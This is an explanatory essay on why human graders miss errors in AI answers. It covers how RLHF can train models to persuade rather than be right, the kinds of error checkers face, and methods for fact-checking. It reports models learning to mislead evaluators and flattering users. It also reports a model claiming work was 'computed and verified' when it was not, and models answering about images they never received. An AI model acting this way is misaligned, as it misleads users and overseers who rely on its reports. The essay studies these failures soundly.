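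Graders missed errors partly because they had little time. They earned 60p for checking a pair of answers, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to look for seven kinds of error in both answers, which was too fast to look up many facts.

Inattention doesn't explain why graders miss errors, at least in the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues. The researchers sometimes included an answer to a different request, and graders rated it lower more than 97% of the time. But the graders also marked these misplaced answers as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often than the others, although answering the wrong request doesn't make an answer either of those things. Their low opinion of the whole answer seems to have affected how they judged each part, and a good first impression could hide errors in the same way.

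A separate group gave each answer in that first experiment a single score for overall quality, using any criteria they liked. Refusing a request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. In the later experiment, assertiveness and quality scores correlated at 0.68. Some of that may reflect better answers being more assertive, but training a model to raise its quality scores may also train it to sound sure.

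### Separate criteria, one impression

Asking graders to score accuracy separately from style may not solve the problem. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, found that three evaluators at the University of Aveiro in Portugal, all members of the research team, had trouble separating the two. The evaluators rated answers from ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Mistral's Le Chat in three rounds, with 10, 7 and 6 prompts.

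In the first round, the form listed criteria such as correctness, depth and relevance, but the evaluators' comments often showed that they had judged one criterion under another's heading. One complained that a clear and complete answer was too brief. They tended to reward extra material even when it was irrelevant, and the number of references more than their quality. When the team asked about bus passengers' rights when a trip is delayed, Gemini produced 1,551 words and Le Chat 386, and the evaluators did not always object to the padding.

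The questions in the last round were about things that do not exist, including a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly answered that the charter did not exist, but then listed changes in UNESCO's policy as if it did. None of the three evaluators reported a problem, although they knew what the study was for.

Oliveira and colleagues also conclude that evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. That is plausible, but their study can't establish it. The evidence is mostly their interpretation of three people's scores and comments, and they couldn't isolate the effect of density because both the questions and the rating form changed from round to round. Their finding that evaluators merged criteria is better supported, because Hosking and colleagues found a similar effect with many more graders.

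### Recent evidence on graders and feedback

Even labels that researchers treat as correct can contain many missed errors. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined 500 summaries that an earlier dataset had labelled as consistent with their source texts, and found factual inconsistencies in 128 of them, about a quarter. A language model suggested possible inconsistencies, which the researchers then reviewed.

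Some graders hardly read the text. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) describes spending almost £800 on crowdworkers to grade summaries, after several pilots and with a bonus for passing an attention check. The check was meant to be simple and visible, but only 24% passed. The language models Gemma 3 and o3-mini both passed it. Better recruitment could fix inattention, but Hosking and colleagues' graders were paying attention and still missed most of the errors.

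Learning the right answer afterwards may help more. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people answered questions with a helpful or unhelpful assistant, which either gave them a hint or discussed the question with them. In discussions without feedback, the assistant persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for a true answer and 48% of the time when it argued for a false one.

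When people got feedback, their reliance on the unhelpful assistant's hints fell from 29% to 4% over the opening questions, while their reliance on helpful hints hardly changed. They seem to have become better at telling bad hints from good ones, not just more suspicious of all hints. In discussions, the unhelpful assistant's success fell from 61% to 42%, but that trend was not statistically significant.

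When people received feedback, they also rated the helpful assistants as more reliable and less often incorrect than the unhelpful ones, but without feedback these ratings did not differ significantly. A grader who never finds out which answers were right may be in a similar position, and a developer would learn little about reliability from such ratings.

### How ratings become a training signal

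Developers train models on ratings using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They start with a model that can already respond to requests. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a grader picks the one they think is better. The developers collect many thousands of these choices.

People are too slow and expensive to rate every answer that a model writes during training, so the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to imitate them. It takes a request and an answer and produces a score, r. Training adjusts the scores to fit the graders' choices, usually with this formula:

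probability that graders prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If graders prefer A to B half the time, A and B should get the same score. If they prefer A 60% of the time, A's score should be higher by the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41.

The original model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the software adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty, with a weight called β, discourages it from moving too far from the way it wrote before. If this process ran to its ideal end point, the odds of the model writing A instead of B would change as follows:

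odds after = odds before × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Suppose A is a confident wrong answer, B is a hesitant right one, and graders prefer A 60% of the time. At a β of 0.1, the odds of writing A go up by a factor of 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58. At a β of 0.5, they go up by a factor of only 2.25. Real training stops short of the ideal, but the example shows how a mild preference among graders can become a strong tendency in a model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions linking preference data to this kind of drift.

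By the same arithmetic, training favours right answers whenever graders can recognise them. If graders prefer right answers to wrong ones 80% of the time, training strongly favours right answers. A model can raise its score by being right more often or by being more convincing, and the result depends on which the graders notice and which is easier to learn.

A reward model can learn the wrong lesson even when graders make no mistakes. One example is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that graders in one of Anthropic's datasets tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. But *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of human choices and found no such general preference. Graders often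 favoured agreement when the user's claim was valid, which is reasonable. But if most claims in a dataset are valid, a reward model may learn to score agreement highly in all cases. Similarly, if most confident answers in the data are right, it could learn to favour confident wording even when the answer is wrong.

### Wen and colleagues' test of RLHF

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on whether this happens, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models on two tasks and had people judge answers from before and after the training, without telling them which were which.

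In one task, a model based on Llama 2 7B read a passage, averaging about 5,000 tokens, and a question with two possible answers. It had to choose an answer and argue for it. The judges were 35 people with experience of reading and answering questions, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

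In the other task, a model based on DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote short programs to solve problems. Ten students with Python experience had 10 minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

For the passages, the team tried two reward models: a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the programming result is based on a stand-in for human ratings, which scored each program on whether it passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This imitated the judges, who had written two or three simple tests per program in a pilot study.

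| Setting | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All judgements that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval, the share of answers that the judges thought were correct, rose in every setting, while the share that actually were correct barely improved. With the general reward, correctness fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), one of the later papers to rely on the experiment.

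Wen and colleagues call a wrong answer that the judges accept a false positive. For passages, with the task-specific reward, the judges rejected 59% of wrong answers before the training and 35% after it, so the false-positive rate rose by 24.1 points. They would have done better by tossing a coin. For programs, the share rejected fell from 70% to 52%, and the false-positive rate rose by 18.3 points. The comparison used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after the training, so harder questions do not explain the change.

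The judges kept up their effort after the models were trained. They still used the full three minutes on passages, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's. The change was in the answers. Both versions of the passage model made up evidence, but the untrained version's evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained version defended the same answer throughout and supported it with convincing statistics or selected quotations. The trained programming model wrote denser code that was harder to follow, and its faulty programs could pass all three to five tests a judge wrote.

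Wen and colleagues also trained models with a score based on actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the fault lay in the choice of score, not in the training method in general.

### What a check of the code found

Wen and colleagues presented their set-up as a standard one that was not designed to produce misleading answers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this in the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They had planned to build on the experiment, but noticed that the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

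They traced this to how the training code handled the passages. It cut each one to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified 86% to 88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, without the passage, so it could not check a quotation or reward a correct reading.

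The model usually couldn't work out the correct answer, and the reward model couldn't have identified it. The model could therefore rarely score higher by being right, and almost the only way left to raise its score was to argue more persuasively.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the passage task with the general reward. They gave the full story to both models, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%.

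To find out how much of this came from the stories, they cut the stories again and withheld them from the reward model, but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance. This comparison is the strongest part of the critique because the two runs differed only in access to the stories.

The rerun also weakens one of the critique's own claims. The article says the reward model was exploited, meaning that the score rose while accuracy fell, and attributes this "entirely" to the missing stories. But accuracy did not fall in the rerun without the stories, so the change of model or the added reasoning must have played a part. A model whose accuracy stays at chance could still become more convincing, but only human judges could show whether it had, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the study. They also did not rerun the task-specific reward, though its reward model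 lacked the stories too. Each run needed eight specialised processors for about three days, and they had a small academic budget.

The original team replies that both choices were realistic. They say that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts even if the leading developers can. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They maintain that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accept that others may define "unintended" differently.

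The point about time is a good one, as the three-minute pairs in Hosking and colleagues' study show. But a person with three minutes and the passage can still search it for a quotation, as the judges in this experiment could, while a reward model that isn't given the passage can't check anything. The paper also didn't mention that the passages were cut or withheld, so readers had no reason to think the set-up was unusual.

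### What survives

The human results are still evidence about readers, regardless of how the model came to argue as it did. Competent people with the source in front of them and money at stake accepted many more wrong answers once the arguments for those answers had improved. For passages, the hit rate fell by about two-fifths.

The passage task shows what can happen when a model usually can't find the right answer and the scorer can't recognise it. Those conditions may well occur in practice when graders are in a hurry or lack the relevant knowledge, but the experiment doesn't show how often. The task no longer supports the broader claim that ordinary training on ratings has this effect.

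The programming result is harder to judge. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problems and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that confused the judges. Nobody has rerun the experiment without these faults, so it is not known whether they explain the result. Even if the result holds, it shows that a model can learn to satisfy a weak test, which is slightly different from learning to please a person.

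In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the share of a model's answers that received the top satisfaction rating rose by 48% after RLHF, to more than 80%. In one of the benchmarks, four kinds of misleading language also became more frequent, including unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression). The benchmark measured the model's language and does not show how many false statements people believed.

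There has also been at least one public failure, in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, gives an example in which a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet" and the chatbot replied, "That's incredibly powerful." Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products, but they attribute it to feedback from users, who may not reward the same things as paid graders.

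The rerun also suggests a partial remedy, which is to give the source text to the person or program scoring the answers. When the scorer had the text, the same kind of training that had taught a model almost nothing raised its accuracy by 23 points. That scorer was a program that processed the whole story every time, but a paid grader with three minutes may not read past the first page.

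## The kinds of error a checker has to recognise

Giving graders the source text helps only with errors that the source can expose, such as a quotation the model made up. They can't tell from the source whether a later court has overturned the ruling they are reading, or whether the model ran a calculation it reported.

The eight kinds of error below are ordered by what a checker needs to expose them, from errors that careful reading could reveal to errors that only a record of the model's work could. The earlier ones aren't necessarily easier to catch, since readers miss plenty of errors that are visible on the page. Most of the examples come from reports and court filings that had already passed some kind of review.

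### An invalid step between true statements

A checker has to recognise conclusions that ignore the base rate, such as "The test detects 99% of cases of the disease, so someone who tests positive almost certainly has it." The conclusion can be badly wrong even if the detection rate is correct. Suppose one person in 1,000 has the disease, and the test also comes up positive for 5% of healthy people. There will be about 50 false positives for every true positive, so someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of having the disease.

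The sentence reads well because both halves are about the same test and the word "so" makes them sound connected. A reader checking facts may confirm the 99% and move on. A reader can find the error from the text alone by asking whether the first half could be true and the second false, at least if they think to ask about the healthy people.

Contradictions are similar, because a reader can find them by comparing one part of the text with another, without opening another document. In May 2026, EY Canada recalled a 2025 report on loyalty schemes after an investigation concluded that up to 60% of its references were hallucinated. According to AB Magazine, the executive summary put the value of the world's loyalty points at more than US$200bn, with 30% to 50% of them unused, but later pages put the unused points alone at more than US$200bn.

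### An invented source

In 2023, two lawyers in New York filed a brief in a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. It cited and quoted from at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the two lawyers stood by them and supplied copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions.

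Invented citations look right because real ones follow a rigid format, which a model can fill with any names and numbers. A checker can't identify them from the text alone but can usually do so by searching a catalogue. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free service that compares citations with a collection of more than 18 million. Asking the chatbot for a copy of the source is no substitute for this search, as the Avianca lawyers found.

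A working link doesn't prove that a citation is real either. Researchers at Deakin University had ChatGPT write six literature reviews on mental health, and it invented 35 of the 176 citations. Mallett (2025), in *Study*, reports that more than 94% of the invented citations had a DOI, the permanent code that identifies a paper online. Of those DOIs, 64% led to a real paper on an unrelated topic. A checker who opened the link but didn't read the paper's title would have missed these errors.

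Charlotin's database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800. Large firms and public prosecutors have made the same mistake. The elite US firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a judge in April 2026 for a filing with several AI hallucinations, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*. In November, the Guardian reported that a senior Crown prosecutor in England had cited a non-existent case, apparently taken from an AI answer to an internet search. Two High Court judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory", according to the extract in guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

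Expert reviewers miss invented sources too. Fortune (2026) reported that GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting machine-written text and false citations, had found invented references in peer-reviewed papers published by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Reviewers at such conferences mostly judge the research and may never look up the references.

Consultants' clients have had the same experience. In 2025, Deloitte wrote a report for the Australian government on its system for penalising welfare recipients, and the responsible department published it. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, then noticed that it cited a nonexistent book attributed to a professor whose field he knew. Deloitte acknowledged the errors and submitted an amended report. AB Magazine notes that it had to do the same in Canada a month later. Deloitte also repaid the last instalment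 of its A$440,000 Australian contract, reported as A$97,587.11. That figure deserves some caution because it comes from *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an essay that Hetzscholdt published with Claude named as its author.

The most thoroughly examined case is a report that KPMG International published in October 2025 about customer service and "agentic AI", software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. Local KPMG offices issued their own versions, and several trade publications and a major Czech newspaper covered it. Eight months later, GPTZero found the report in an automated search for documents with bad citations. The Financial Times confirmed the errors, and UBS, Britain's National Health Service (NHS), Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what KPMG had written about them, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated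 AI case studies in a report*. Business Today (2026) reported that KPMG then withdrew the report.

GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* counts only five of the KPMG report's 45 citations as accurate. Another 28 seem to refer to a real source but have a reworded title or some other false detail, such as the wrong author, and the other 12 are too vague to trace. GPTZero classes at least 16 of the 45 as hallucinations. It has a product to sell, and it uses the term loosely when it applies it to a real press release with a changed title. But a careful person would not have reworded so many titles by hand, so the pattern is good evidence that nobody at KPMG checked the list.

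### A wrong number, date or name in a true account

When Claude summarised Illingworth's poetry paper, it invented the 27% figure and also dated the paper 2019 instead of 2018. Only Illingworth had reviewed the summary. Other readers might have wondered about the 27%, but they would have had no reason to question the year.

A wrong detail, like the false date in the Suez passage, reads well because everything around it is true. A checker has to look the detail up elsewhere to find the error, unless the text contradicts itself, as EY's did.

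A possible example is KPMG's report, which says "KPMG research" found that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority. In the same month, KPMG published a survey of chief executives in which the figure was 71%, up from 64% the year before. GPTZero allows that there may be an innocent explanation, such as a different survey. KPMG was more clearly wrong about Sara, which it described as a mobile chatbot that can change Emirates passengers' flights. Sara is a robot assistant that Emirates introduced in 2023, and it can't change bookings.

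Looking up a detail works only if the second source is independent of the first. News reports repeated the 55% figure, and GPTZero found ChatGPT and Gemini citing KPMG's report in their answers. Someone who searched for the number would have found several pages giving the same figure, all copied from one source.

### An outdated fact

A statement can be accurate when first written and false by the time a model repeats it. KPMG's report gave figures for Doctolib, an online medical booking company, that seem to date from 2022. It also described Assistant SNCF, an app that the French railway had replaced around the same time. GPTZero's analysts found both while comparing the report with the companies' own pages.

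Outdated statements are hard to catch because a quick search may turn up old pages that were correct when they were published. A checker can look for the most recent source, preferably from whoever is responsible for the fact, and compare dates. Lawyers do this with indexes called citators, which record whether a later court has overturned a decision. A checker can't tell from the text alone that a fact is out of date, but an undated figure that is likely to change is worth checking.

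### A real source that does not say what is claimed

KPMG wrote that the Austrian electricity company Verbund was using AI agents to analyse energy use in real time, in a passage that also mentioned smart appliances and electric cars. The closest match for the citation is a press release about an investment by Verbund's venture capital arm in Qurrent, a Swedish start-up developing software to manage energy across a grid. The press release does not mention AI agents, smart appliances or electric cars. For similar claims about a Japanese railway, KPMG cited what seems to be a 2019 press release that does not mention AI. Another source uses the word "agents" to refer to people.

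These passages seem credible because their citations lead to real organisations and roughly the right subject. A catalogue search would not reveal the error. The checker has to open the source, find the relevant part and compare it with the claim, because the mismatch isn't visible in the text alone.

GPTZero did this for the 33 citations that it could match to a source. It judged that 12 of the sources supported KPMG's claim, seven partly supported it and 14 did not. The accuracy of a citation was a poor guide to whether its source supported the claim. Only one of the five citations that GPTZero counted as accurate led to a source that fully supported the claim, compared with six of the 16 that it classed as hallucinations. The numbers are small and rest on one company's judgements, but they suggest that a checker who only confirmed that sources existed would have made many mistakes, both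 accepting unsupported claims and rejecting supported ones.

Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that one of his court filings contained made-up quotations. The cases were real, but the filing misdescribed them. His correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions in place, and the court ordered him to pay $2,500. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees.

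Connecting a model to a library of real documents reduces fabrication but doesn't guarantee that the documents support its answer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, in which legal research tools that retrieve real sources still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

In milder cases, the summary slightly overstates the source. Illingworth writes that invented references have almost stopped appearing in his own use, but that he now sees correlations reported as causes and limitations reported as findings. He describes a 2025 study that compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original scientific texts. In one part, summaries from three models were nearly five times as likely to contain broad generalisations as experts' summaries of the same medical articles. Newer models generally did worse than older ones, though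 Claude models stayed close to the originals. A reader who opens the source and sees the right topic and numbers could easily miss that "was associated with" has become "causes".

### An accepted false premise

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why the Suez Canal has locks at its southern end, and it replies that the tides are larger in the Red Sea than in the Mediterranean. The statement about the tides is true, but the canal has no locks. The reply reads well because it answers the question, and its most likely reader is the person who asked, who already believed the canal had locks.

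The checker has to look up something the answer takes for granted to find this error. Someone who checks only what the answer states would confirm what it says about the tides and stop. Reading the text can reveal the assumption, particularly if the checker can also see the question, but it can't show that the assumption is false.

A false premise may also explain much of what went wrong at KPMG. GPTZero suspects that someone asked an AI research tool for examples of companies using agentic AI in each country, and that the tool supplied them whether or not they existed. GPTZero's labels fit this explanation. For 11 of the 14 sources that did not support KPMG's claim, the reason it gives is that they contain nothing about AI agents or could not have. But nobody outside KPMG has seen the request, so this is a guess.

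Models sometimes reject a bad question, as Gemini at first did with the fictitious UNESCO charter, but they often attempt questions they should turn down. OpenAI tested two 2025 models, GPT-5 and the older o3, on AbstentionBench, which includes questions that have no proper answer because they are badly posed or lack essential information. GPT-5's reasoning version declined to answer 53% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 44% for o3.

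### True statements that mislead, and decisive omissions

A true sentence can give a false impression because of what the writer left out. For example, "In the trial, 90% of patients who took the drug recovered within a week" is misleading if 90% of the patients who took a placebo did too. Checking the sentence against the trial report would confirm it, and the omission makes the text read better because it is shorter and its message is clearer.

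A checker has to know what a complete account would include, or read enough other sources to find out. The text alone can sometimes show that something is missing. A reader who knows about trials will notice that the sentence doesn't mention a comparison group, but won't know what happened to that group.

Legal work provides the best evidence that current models make errors like this. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, tested AI-written briefs. According to Hicks's summary, even the strongest models sometimes needlessly conceded points or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. The cases they cited were real, and the briefs could look like ordinary legal writing. In Hicks's view, catching such weak arguments takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

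Harvey found these errors because it was testing for them. In an ordinary lawsuit, the other side has a strong reason to look for false statements in a brief but no reason to point out a good argument that the brief omits.

### A report of work the model did not do

A user attaches a 60-page contract and asks for a summary. The upload fails, but the chatbot still replies with a tidy account of the payment terms, the termination clause and the main risks. Some of this may be right, because contracts have a lot in common, but the reply falsely implies that the summary is based on the document.

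OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (August 2025) describes a test that removed the images from a set of questions about images. o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT‑5. A question about a chart usually makes clear what sort of answer is needed, so a model can produce a believable number without the chart.

The improvement did not carry over to the next models. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how often models answered questions about images that had been deleted. When the questions had strict rules about the form of the answer, such as an instruction to output only an integer, GPT-5.1 answered about 34% of the time and GPT-5.2 answered 88.8% of the time. GPT-5.2 tended to follow the rule when it should have reported that the image was missing. The strict rules explain only part of its high rate, because it still answered 54% of the time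 when the rules were lenient, compared with 34% for GPT-5.1. This test is deliberately hard, and a model can get worse at it while becoming more honest in everyday use. In real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI found that the share of responses that misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2.

Models can also misreport work on files they did receive. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol edited an internal research draft to say that an equation had been "computed and verified", although the model's reasoning showed that it had not been. When challenged, the model examined the script and found that it had simply been given the expected result. OpenAI's monitoring software, which can read the model's reasoning, flagged the incident. In simulated ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported completed work about 30% less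 often than GPT-5.5.

The text alone can almost never reveal that a model has falsely claimed to have done a calculation, because it can write "computed and verified" either way. The checker needs the file, the script or a log of what the model did. An independent recalculation could show that the result is wrong, but a correct result would not show whether the model did the work.

The table sets out what it takes to expose each kind of error.

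| Error | Why it reads well | What exposes it | Can the text alone reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid step | Both statements are true and a linking word joins them | Asking whether the first could be true and the second false | Yes, given some knowledge of the subject |
| Invented source | The citation has the right format | A catalogue search, then a look at the title | No |
| Wrong number, date or name | Everything around it is true | An independent source for that detail | Only if the text contradicts itself |
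| Outdated fact | It was once true, and old pages confirm it | The most recent source | No, though a missing date is a reason to check |
| Real source that does not say what is claimed | The source exists and is on the right subject | Reading the relevant passage | No |
| Accepted false premise | It answers the question | Looking up what the answer takes for granted | It can show the premise, but not that it is false |
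| Misleading selection or omission | Each statement is true and the message is clear | Wider reading, or knowledge of the case | It can sometimes show a gap, but not what belongs there |
| Work not done | A false report has the same wording as a true one | The file, the script or a log | Almost never |

### Why public cases overstate false citations

Invented sources probably make up a larger share of the errors in public cases than of all errors, because public cases include only the errors that people caught, and invented sources are much easier to catch than most other kinds. *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, an analysis of 342 entries in Charlotin's database, found invented cases or citations in 91% of them.

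Suppose that AI-assisted documents contain 1,000 errors, of which 100 are invented sources and 900 are of other kinds. If people catch half of the invented sources and 5% of the rest, the public will hear about 50 invented sources and 45 other errors. Invented sources would make up 53% of the known errors but 10% of all errors. These catch rates are guesses, but there are good reasons to expect a large gap between them.

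The most obvious reason is the amount of work involved. A program can check whether a source exists, and GPTZero found the KPMG report by running such a search over many documents. GPTZero says its tool catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations, with a higher rate of false alarms because it flags anything it can't verify online. No comparable search would find every document that omits an important fact. GPTZero's analysts found KPMG's false claims about Verbund and the others only because the citations had already drawn their attention to the report, and they did not try to check every claim in it.

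An invented source is also hard to defend. A lawyer can argue that a real case supports a point even if most judges would disagree, but nobody can argue that a non-existent case exists. An invented source also suggests that a machine was involved. People have always got dates wrong and read too much into sources, so those mistakes may never be recorded as AI errors. Even false citations leave some doubt, and the barrister Matthew Lee warns in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) that an entry in his collection doesn't establish that anyone used AI.

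With some exceptions, Charlotin's database includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin states that it does not cover false citations more broadly. The database therefore misses invented cases that no judge noticed and most subtler errors.

This makes recent trends hard to interpret. Robert reports that new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, which is plausible and fits Illingworth's experience. Lawyers may also be checking their citations more often, and cases that come to light later could raise the latest figures. A fall in invented cases also doesn't show that misdescribed cases or missing arguments are falling.

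Checking everything in a set of texts, whether or not it looks wrong, would better show how common each kind of error is. The Deakin researchers did something close to this for ChatGPT's 176 citations. They found that 35 were invented and 64 were to real sources but had mistakes in the details, such as a wrong date or page number. These less conspicuous mistakes were nearly twice as common as the inventions, even without counting any sources that didn't support the claims they were cited for.

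## Checking the facts in a text

The Deakin researchers checked all 176 citations because the count was the purpose of their study. Most readers have less time and must choose which claims to look up. Suppose a nurse who is writing a leaflet about booster doses asks a chatbot how long the first COVID-19 vaccines worked, and gets this reply:

> Pfizer and BioNTech tested their COVID-19 vaccine in a trial of more than 44,000 people aged 16 and over. Over six months it was about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19 (PubMed record 34407296). Its protection did not weaken during that time (Thomas et al., New England Journal of Medicine, 2021). Most volunteers guessed correctly whether they had received the vaccine or a placebo.

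The reply is invented, but the trial is real and so are both of the papers cited.

### Writing down what you know

Before opening the reply, the nurse should write down what they already believe and how sure they are. They might write that the vaccine was over 90% effective at first, that its protection probably wore off, and that they have no idea how big the trial was. After reading a fluent answer, they will find it harder to tell which of these things they knew beforehand.

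The support for this step is indirect. People in the Moses illusion and chatbot experiments often failed to use knowledge they had, and a written note makes a conflict with the text easier to notice. Writing the note also tests whether readers know a subject as well as they feel they do, since that feeling can mislead them. In *The Decision to Verify*, an experiment on when people check a chatbot's answers (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), people who felt more familiar with the topic were less likely to answer correctly when the chatbot was wrong.

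The nurse's memory isn't good evidence about the vaccine, but its conflict with the third sentence of the reply is a reason to check that sentence early.

### Splitting the text into claims

The next job is to split the reply into its separate claims:

1. Pfizer and BioNTech tested their COVID-19 vaccine in a trial of more than 44,000 people aged 16 and over.
2. The vaccine was about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19 over six months.
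3. The vaccine's protection did not weaken over those six months.
4. Most volunteers guessed correctly whether they had received the vaccine or a placebo.

The citations add two more claims, that the PubMed record supports the second statement and that the paper by Thomas and colleagues supports the third.

Each claim has to make sense without the rest of the reply, so "it" has become "the vaccine". Each claim also has to keep its qualifiers. Without the word "symptomatic", the second claim would wrongly apply the 91% figure to every infection. Language models can split text into claims fairly well. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted. One claim distorted the original text, and 13 were unclear without their context.

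Deciding how finely to split is harder. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a checking program that tended to accept a compound claim when the evidence supported only part of it. The first claim above is still compound, since it covers who ran the trial, how many people took part and how old they were. One line of the trial's report can settle all three, so the nurse can reasonably keep the claim whole if they check every part. Splitting too finely is also risky, because every fragment may be true while the full sentence is false. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) therefore tests rechecking each fragment with the full claim in view.

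The list should include claims with no citation, such as the first and fourth. *DEER* (2025) points out that programs for checking citations usually skip claims without one.

### Why a grade for the whole text hides errors

A single accuracy mark is a poor way to grade a text. If graders mark it "mostly right", readers can't tell which part is wrong. If graders mark it wrong for any error, a text with one slip gets the same mark as a text with thirty.

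In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) showed how often true and false statements occur together. They asked three AI systems for short biographies of 183 people. Annotators split the biographies into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and checked them against Wikipedia. The biographies averaged 26 to 41 facts, depending on the system. ChatGPT's sentences averaged 4.4 facts, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

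The score for a biography is simple:

FActScore = facts that the source supports ÷ all facts in the text

A system's score is its average over the biographies it agreed to write. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Developers have since replaced all of these versions, so the scores are out of date, but the method still applies.

The formula counts a fact only if one chosen source supports it, so a true fact that Wikipedia omits lowers the system's score. It also gives every fact the same weight and does not penalize omissions. One biography of Mary I of England scored well even though it explained how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it.

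In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues took the method beyond biographies with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. As *ElementCheck* (2026) describes it, a language model splits an answer into facts, searches the web for each one, and judges whether the results support it. SAFE also rewrites vague references and drops facts that seem irrelevant to the question. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), the developers of a later tool, VeriScore, objected that dropping these facts threw out many verifiable claims. VeriScore instead extracts only verifiable claims, leaving out things like opinions.

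Newer checkers also read more of each source. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested several checkers on 621 claims from AI-written research reports. SAFE, which judges from short search-engine extracts, gave the right verdict on 55.9% and recognised only 41% of the supported claims. With the same underlying model, a checker that retrieved full documents and went back to them with follow-up questions was right on 83.4%. The evidence for a claim in a long report is often spread over a document, so a person who reads only the search results is likely to miss it too.

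### Deciding what to check first

Claims deserve attention according to how much depends on them and how likely they are to be wrong. A claim that sets a patient's dose should be checked before one that nobody will act on, even if the first has a 10% chance of being wrong and the second has a 30% chance.

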